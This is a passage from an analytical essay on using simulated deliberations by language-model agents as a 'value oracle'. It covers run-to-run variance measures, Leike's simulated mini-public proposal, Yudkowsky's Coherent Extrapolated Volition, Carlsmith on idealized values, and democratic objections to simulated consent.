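### Votes, shares and texts

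No single measure captures every way in which two runs can differ:

| Result | Usual measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Winning option | Flip rate | The size of the majority |
| Vote share | Standard deviation between runs | Whether the majority changed |
| Agreed text | Similarity score | A reversal in nearly identical words |
| Agreed text | A model's judgment | The judge's own errors |
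| Course of the debate | Influence of each agent | Whether agents would have moved anyway |

The flip rate and the standard deviation complement each other, and reporting both takes no extra runs. The index λ from the policy committees can't replace either, because it measures only relative growth.

Nogueira and colleagues suggest running each conversation several times and reporting the majority verdict. This makes the reported result more stable but hides how divided the runs were. If 60 percent of runs favor penalties, a reader who sees only the majority verdict won't learn that 40 percent opposed them.

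Texts are harder to compare. "The city should lower its speed limits" and "The city should not lower its speed limits" differ by one word, so they may get a higher similarity score than two paraphrases of the same proposal. A judge model can classify texts by what they recommend, but it makes mistakes. If it misclassifies 5 percent of the texts at random when choosing between two verdicts, two runs that agree will appear to disagree 9.5 percent of the time.

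Nogueira and colleagues measured how much judges differ by having four models read the same 300 conversations. Each pair of models agreed in 78 to 90 percent of cases, and most disagreements arose because the models drew the line between a neutral answer and a slight leaning in different places. An experimenter should therefore have the judge read some texts more than once, and have a second judge read them too, before attributing a difference to the deliberation. With human participants, a better test is to let them rank the statements from several runs. If they find two statements equally acceptable, the difference in wording may not matter.

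Two runs can also reach the same verdict in very different ways. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, argue that votes and consensus can't reveal whether one agent dominated or the group agreed too early. They count how often other agents move toward each agent's previous position, giving more weight to moves that a judge model considers well reasoned. From each agent's share s of the total influence, they calculate

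asymmetry = 1 − H / ln A, where H = −Σ s ln s

and A is the number of agents. The result is 0 if three agents have equal influence, 1 if one agent has all of it, and about 0.42 if the shares are 80, 10 and 10 percent. If asymmetry is high in every run but a different agent dominates each time, the verdict probably depends on who takes the lead.

The measure counts any move toward a colleague's position as influence, so it can include coincidental moves. Agents in the Korean rooms made similar moves even in sealed monologues. Pitre and colleagues use separate formulas for positions on a scale and for unordered options, because when options are unordered, a move from A to C is no larger than a move from A to B.

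### Who chooses the settings and their weights

An average over settings depends on which settings are included. In the example with four settings, equal weights give "yes" in 55 percent of runs. If setting D receives half the total weight, the figure falls to 40 percent and the majority answer changes. Adding two rewordings of D that behave the same way has the same effect, even if nobody explicitly changes the weights.

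A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest components. The majority verdict is therefore independent of the weights only if every setting favors the same side. An experimenter can check this without deciding which weights are right. In the example, the probabilities range from 0.1 to 0.9, so the majority verdict depends on the weights.

When the verdict changes with a parameter, the right response depends on the parameter. If the verdict depends on the layout of the prompt, averaging over layouts hides a defect that the experimenter should fix or at least report. If it depends on the choice of participants, the weights in the average should match the population. For example, if a third of the citizens are over 60, personas over 60 should fill about a third of the seats.

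Language models have no defined population to sample from. Weighting every available model equally would favor the companies that release the most versions. Weighting models by their accuracy requires human data on a closely related question, because configurations in Cummins's study that did well on one task often did poorly on another. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three types of prompt as a sample from the strategies that people commonly use. This is reasonable for describing the results users are likely to get, but a prompt's popularity among researchers is not evidence that it represents citizens well.

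The briefing is the most contentious choice, since facts that one side considers essential may seem slanted to the other. Organizers of real deliberations often let both sides help prepare the materials. In a simulation, both sides could likewise help choose the settings by proposing briefings and wordings before any run, much as Zaghouani would have participants agree on the weights for a mediator's score. If the sides still disagree about how to weight the settings, the experimenter can publish the probability for each setting but has no neutral way to combine the probabilities into one verdict.

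## Using simulated people to decide what is valuable

An experimenter who only wants to forecast a citizens' panel can publish a probability for each setting. Plans that use simulated people as a value oracle need a single answer. A value oracle is a procedure whose output counts as the answer to what people value or would value on reflection. If a rerun can reverse the output, the procedure may give two answers to the same question.

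### From recorded discussions to an idealized humanity

In *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, starts from a problem of scale. Citizens could write the principles for a chatbot through a democratic process, but they couldn't judge each of the millions of training examples to which a company applies those principles. A real mini-public, a small group of randomly selected citizens who deliberate on an issue, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and takes weeks or months. Leike proposes a cheaper approximation in four steps:

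1. Collect questions of value that need an answer now, such as what a chatbot should say when someone asks about abortion.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on them with help from AI assistants, and record the discussions and decisions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background text.
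4. For a new question, let copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate, then combine their conclusions into an answer.

ChatGPT, for example, could have a button for objecting to a response. Pressing it would start a simulated mini-public on whether the response was appropriate, and the user could read the discussion or join it. If the panel judged the response inappropriate, the case could go to human reviewers. Leike does not want to replace human deliberation and thinks people should always take part in important decisions.

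He would check whether an answer is robust by rerunning the simulation with other backgrounds and other ways of combining votes. He doesn't mention rerunning it with nothing changed. Without such a rerun, a developer couldn't tell whether a second panel decided differently because of its members or by chance.

Most of the experiments on simulated deliberation simply told a general-purpose model whom to play instead of training it on recordings of real deliberations. In *DEBATE*, training on human discussions brought agents' stated positions closer to people's, so Leike's panels might be more realistic than the Korean rooms, though not necessarily more stable from run to run.

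Leike describes his proposal as a step toward a much more ambitious one, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It proposes that a superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together". In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is box B, even though he chose A. The proposal applies the same reasoning to what people would want if they had more time to think and had grown morally. It also includes people's influence on one another, since what each person would decide alone is a poor guide to how humanity would develop.

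Yudkowsky expected that such an extrapolation would sometimes give no definite answer. He uses "spread" for unpredictable results, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

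Leike's panels would represent people's current values rather than extrapolate in this way, and developers would record new deliberations when those values changed. He acknowledges that moral progress would then be no faster than it is among humans.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal of the more ambitious kind precisely. Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means giving an AI a procedure that determines what is valuable instead of a list of values. In Christiano's version, as described in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a simulated person with unlimited computing power could create a community of helpers and think for as long as necessary. The process would end in a number, which the AI would try to maximize. Christiano considered this the first precise goal that would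 not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

An exact definition of this kind has no rerun variance, because it picks out a single number. One participant in the discussion still worried that the process could be chaotic, because the simulated person has to build an environment from scratch and an early choice could affect all the later ones. If so, a brain scan taken a day later might define a different goal. In practice, the AI would also have to estimate the result instead of computing it, and its estimates could vary.

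### The argument from variance

The experiments suggest an argument against treating any one simulated verdict as an oracle's answer:

1. The answer to a question about what people value does not depend on features that are irrelevant to the question, such as a random seed or a line break.
2. The verdict of a simulated deliberation often does depend on such features.
3. So the verdict of a single run is not, merely because the simulation produced it, the answer.

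The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is narrower than it may seem. Two runs that reach opposite verdicts can't both be right, but one of them can be, and a verdict can be evidence about the answer without settling it. Suppose one of two options is right and a simulation picks A in 60 percent of its runs. A single run is then right 60 percent of the time if A is right, and 40 percent of the time if it isn't. Variation limits how reliable a run can be, but a lack of variation doesn't make runs reliable, because a simulation that always picks A is either right in every run or wrong in every run.

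The first premise is easy to accept for seeds and line breaks. It is harder to apply to speaking order or briefings, but the argument doesn't depend on those cases, because formatting alone changed the policy committees' recommendations.

A more serious objection is that some questions may have no single answer. If people could reasonably settle on either of two policies, an oracle might return either one without being wrong. Yudkowsky accepts something like this. He grants that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could alter humanity's future, and he jokes about choosing the AI's random seeds by rolling dice. If several outcomes each look best by their own standard, he is content with any of them that is a nice place to live.

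This defense works only if both answers are acceptable, and the split between runs can't establish that. A simulation that gave a good answer in 60 percent of its runs and a terrible one in the rest would produce the same split.

Real assemblies' decisions can depend on accidents too, so one might also object that the premise would discredit them. The premise does count against treating an assembly's decision as a discovery about values. But a real assembly can still have authority because citizens took part and accept the procedure. A simulated assembly lacks that source of authority, so it depends much more on being accurate.

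The second premise holds only for some questions. The Korean personas, for example, ended in favor of cash support almost every time. Engineers could also make any simulation repeatable by fixing the seed, the arithmetic and the wording, but fixing a different seed might have produced a different verdict.

### Publishing the split or averaging it away

A defender of simulated deliberation could report how often each verdict occurs instead of a single verdict. This is more honest and shows when a question is close, but the percentage is hard to interpret. If 60 percent of runs favor penalties, it doesn't follow that 60 percent of citizens do, or that there is a 60 percent chance that citizens would favor them after discussion. The figure describes one model under one set of instructions, and another model might give 20 percent.

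Someone must also turn the percentages into a decision. Suppose that two ChatGPT users object to the same response, and a simulated panel sides with the objection in 40 percent of its runs. If each objection gets one run, there is a 48 percent chance that only one of the two users will get a human review. Leike's system could avoid this by running the panel several times and having people decide every case where the runs disagree.

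Averaging over runs and settings produces a single answer that depends much less on chance, but it keeps any error the runs share. Someone also has to choose the weights, which requires a value judgment before the oracle can produce an answer.

Averages can also be incoherent when the questions are connected. Suppose everyone agrees that a country should build a reactor only if it is safe enough and the country needs the power, and three runs end like this:

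| Run | Safe enough? | Power needed? | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of runs | Yes | Yes | No |

Each run is consistent, but a majority of runs accepts each of the two conditions for building the reactor, and a majority still decides against building it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An experimenter can avoid it by averaging only the final decisions or only the reasons, but the two methods give opposite results here.

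### Acting only on verdicts that survive every test

A more cautious oracle would act only when the verdict stays the same across all the seeds, wordings, orders and models that its designers try. This reply is the closest to Yudkowsky's own proposal, under which an AI should leave options open and wait for humanity to decide if the extrapolation shows significant spread. If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

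Yudkowsky also wanted a warning to require less evidence than a command. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant descendants will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. Later in the same essay, he demoted his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, because they could make it too hard to correct the programmers' first design. The rules therefore illustrate his cautious approach but are not a settled part of his proposal.

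A verdict can also survive every test because the models share an error, as all six did in the reactor simulation.

The standard becomes harder to meet with each added test. A verdict with a 95 percent chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 36 percent chance of passing them all. Anyone who can add a setting to the tests therefore has something close to a veto. For example, a company that dislikes a verdict can look for a wording that overturns it.

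Waiting isn't always neutral either. A chatbot has to respond somehow while the question about abortion is pending, even if only by declining to answer. It can also be unclear which choice counts as doing nothing. When the Korean panel met, the government had already suspended work on the reactors, so a preference for inaction could have meant keeping the suspension or keeping to the original construction plan.

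### Whether longer reflection would converge

Perhaps the variation would disappear if the agents were better informed and deliberated for long enough. The oracle could then report the conclusion they reached from every starting point. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a hope of this kind in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), which is about the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value.

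Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate machines that reflect patterns of light, and can't explain their appeal to the ordinary Joe, who would prefer happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that ordinary Joe would also value if he understood it, or his values may have become alien to ordinary Joe. Galaxy Joe's full information doesn't tell us which is true, since someone who knows all the facts still has to resolve conflicts between their values. The result may also depend on the order in which the person read certain books or had certain experiences.

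People could choose the procedure for idealizing themselves, but their present preferences about it may conflict or be mistaken. If their idealized selves choose it instead, the definition becomes circular. A person who has been through the procedure may approve of it, but successful brainwashing could produce the same approval.

There is also no obvious place to stop. Carlsmith wonders why, if ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. Simulated deliberations have a smaller version of this problem, because the question of health financing gives no reason to choose 20 rounds over some other number.

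Carlsmith does not rule out convergence and expects at least partial agreement. For example, few of anyone's plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. This supports a limited version of the cautious oracle, which would only rule out options that a person would reject after practically any form of reflection. It would be little help in choosing between penalties and voluntary efforts, for instance, since both have reasonable supporters.

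Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the expectation of convergence more broadly. They call the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which a mathematician can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. They think one can likewise build a theory of AI safety without assuming convergence. They cite evidence that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think, and argue that societies hold together through institutions such as courts and legislatures, which let people live with disagreements they never resolve.

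Leibo and colleagues' main example of the axiom is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which fits it only in part. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that everyone would converge on a single moral theory, and his AI is supposed to act only where people's idealized wishes cohere. They credit him with this caution but object that he still gives the idealized wishes precedence over what people want now and treats present disagreement as something to filter out.

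The cited evidence is about real people, so it can't refute a claim about perfectly informed ones. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build an oracle on that claim. Simulations are poor evidence for it because simulated agents tend to agree more readily than humans do. If simulated people converged on one ethics, that might only be because they all run on the same model.

### Values that people make as they deliberate

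The remaining reply is to accept that the process partly creates the values it reports. On this view, people form their opinions on reactors or parental leave by listening and arguing, rather than arriving with complete but hidden ones, and they might have formed different opinions on another weekend. Different verdicts then need not be errors, and the first premise of the argument is false wherever the process determines the answer rather than some prior fact.

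Carlsmith comes close to this view. He thinks that people have to create some of their values through choice and can't discover them all by working out what an idealized self would choose. If citizens create their values by deliberating, a language model that deliberates in their place has not created those values for them. Carlsmith suggests treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may follow or ignore. A simulated panel could have the same role, and people would then be free to reject its conclusions about what is valuable.

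Even someone who accepts this view has reason to distinguish between causes of a changed decision. A citizen who changes her mind after hearing how a neighbor lost his job can later explain the change and stand by it. If a simulated committee's decision changed because a server grouped its requests differently, nobody's reasons produced the change, even though the transcript may contain a similar-sounding explanation.

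### Noise, a poor model and real indeterminacy

A simulation that splits six to four may be noisy, it may represent people badly, or it may correctly show that people could go either way. Rerunning it can't separate these explanations, because each can produce the same split. Comparisons with people could do so:

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the simulator | Rounding or random draws tip the vote | The split changes with the temperature or number format, while matching human panels mostly agree |
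| A poor model of people | Agents follow the model's tendencies instead of the views of those they represent | Verdicts change with the model, or differ consistently from those of matching human panels |
| Real indeterminacy | Informed people could settle on either option | Matching human panels split in similar proportions, and more time or information doesn't unite them |

Yudkowsky's "spread" covers outcomes that are unpredictable because they are random, because they depend on unknown facts, or because the calculation is too hard. Grouping these makes sense for an AI that has to decide whether to act, since it should be careful in every case. Someone who wants to improve the oracle needs to distinguish the causes. Repeatable arithmetic or more runs can reduce the effects of noise, and better human data may correct a poor model, but if the outcome is really indeterminate, there is no error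 to fix.

The explanations can also combine. For example, a split between the Korean rooms on penalties and voluntary efforts could reflect noise, real indeterminacy or both.

An experiment could test this more directly. Suppose simulated rooms tend to favor penalties when someone mentions illegal dumping early, and voluntary efforts when someone first mentions the cost of inspections. Researchers could have some human groups start with the first argument and others with the second. If the human groups diverged in the same way, the simulation would have at least partly captured how people make up their minds. If they didn't, the dependence on the opening argument would more likely be a quirk of the model.

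Researchers could also evaluate simulated panels against past deliberative polls. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, used such polls to evaluate the influence of six language models on 4,088 Americans. A good score would show that a simulation predicts the results of deliberative polls, but not that it predicts what people would value after ideal reflection.

Leike likewise considers agreement with real mini-publics the measure closest to what matters, although it is the most expensive. He points out that developers can make this comparison properly only when the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could hold the same deliberation. But he also sees an advantage in simulating people whom no organizer could recruit, such as an Asian transgender man who was born in Sweden in the 1950s and likes Greg Egan's novels. The simulation would be hardest to check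 for these additional people.

Checking becomes harder still as the oracle's answers move further from what people think today. Yudkowsky calls an extrapolation short-distance if people would readily agree with it once someone explained it, so researchers can test one by explaining it and asking people whether they agree. People today would find a long-distance extrapolation incomprehensible, so no survey can confirm it. A developer could still measure its stability, but that can't replace a comparison with people, because even a program that always prints "yes" is perfectly stable.

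### Looking for arguments instead of answers

Variation matters much less when the aim is to find arguments, as Jang and colleagues suggest. People can judge an argument on its merits whichever seed produced it. An experimenter may even want the runs to differ. If an argument comes up in 5 percent of runs, 20 runs have a 64 percent chance of producing it at least once, and 60 runs have a 95 percent chance.

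The number of runs that contain an argument is weak evidence of how many people would make it or find it convincing. A model may also never produce arguments that matter to a group it has learned little about, and more runs won't reveal the omission. Organizers would still need to ask members of that group. They would also have to choose which arguments to show, and that choice could influence a real discussion.

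Simulated deliberations could also help organizers test their materials. If one sentence in a briefing reverses the verdict in many runs, the organizers could show that sentence to advocates on both sides before the real event. This is less risky than treating the simulated verdict as the answer, because a false alarm would take an hour of the organizers' time, while a wrong verdict could become policy.

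Language models can also assist a discussion without playing any of the participants. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, mentions uses such as summarizing contributions and facilitating discussion. A mediator's design can still affect the outcome, but participants can read a summary of their own views and object to it.

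### Why simulated consent is not consent

Even if a simulation perfectly predicted what a real assembly would decide, there would still be a democratic objection to replacing the assembly with it. People have to give consent themselves, and they can refuse or withdraw it. If a patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon has to ask before operating, even after correctly predicting that the patient would agree. Similarly, citizens haven't accepted a policy just because a simulation predicts that they would.

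Yudkowsky takes a similar position about dealings between humans. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow that person's volition over their protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, partly because humans are unreliable at extrapolation and too inclined to interfere in one another's lives. Language models that play citizens have not been shown to extrapolate reliably either, and the people who run them may be too inclined to interfere.

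Leike raises several democratic objections to his own proposal. Part of a mini-public's appeal is that anyone might be selected, but most people would have no role in a simulated one. The few whose deliberations the developers record would have far more influence than everyone else. The process would rely on technology that most people don't understand, and if it produced a bad decision, there would be no citizens to hold responsible.

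He also suggests that developers could make simulated participants more willing to compromise than the people they represent, though he notes that this would make them less faithful. It would also undermine the result as a sign of consent. If a real landlord and tenant would have ended their negotiation without a deal, an agreement between more accommodating copies of them does not commit either person.

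Connor (2026) makes a related criticism of Polis, an online platform that collects short statements and people's votes on them to look for points of agreement. She argues that its developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find, whereas people used to reach it by talking to one another. People who work out a compromise know what they gave up and why, but a person who receives the same text from a simulation may agree with every word without having made any commitment to the other parties.

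The best defense of simulated panels is that the alternative is often worse. Leike points out that technology companies already make most of these decisions on their own, and that commercial incentives may settle questions of value by default. A published simulation that anyone can inspect and challenge could be better than a policy that a few employees write in private. But the simulation would only be consultation and would not give the company a mandate. A company that follows the panel's advice has still made the decision itself, and the public can hold it responsible.
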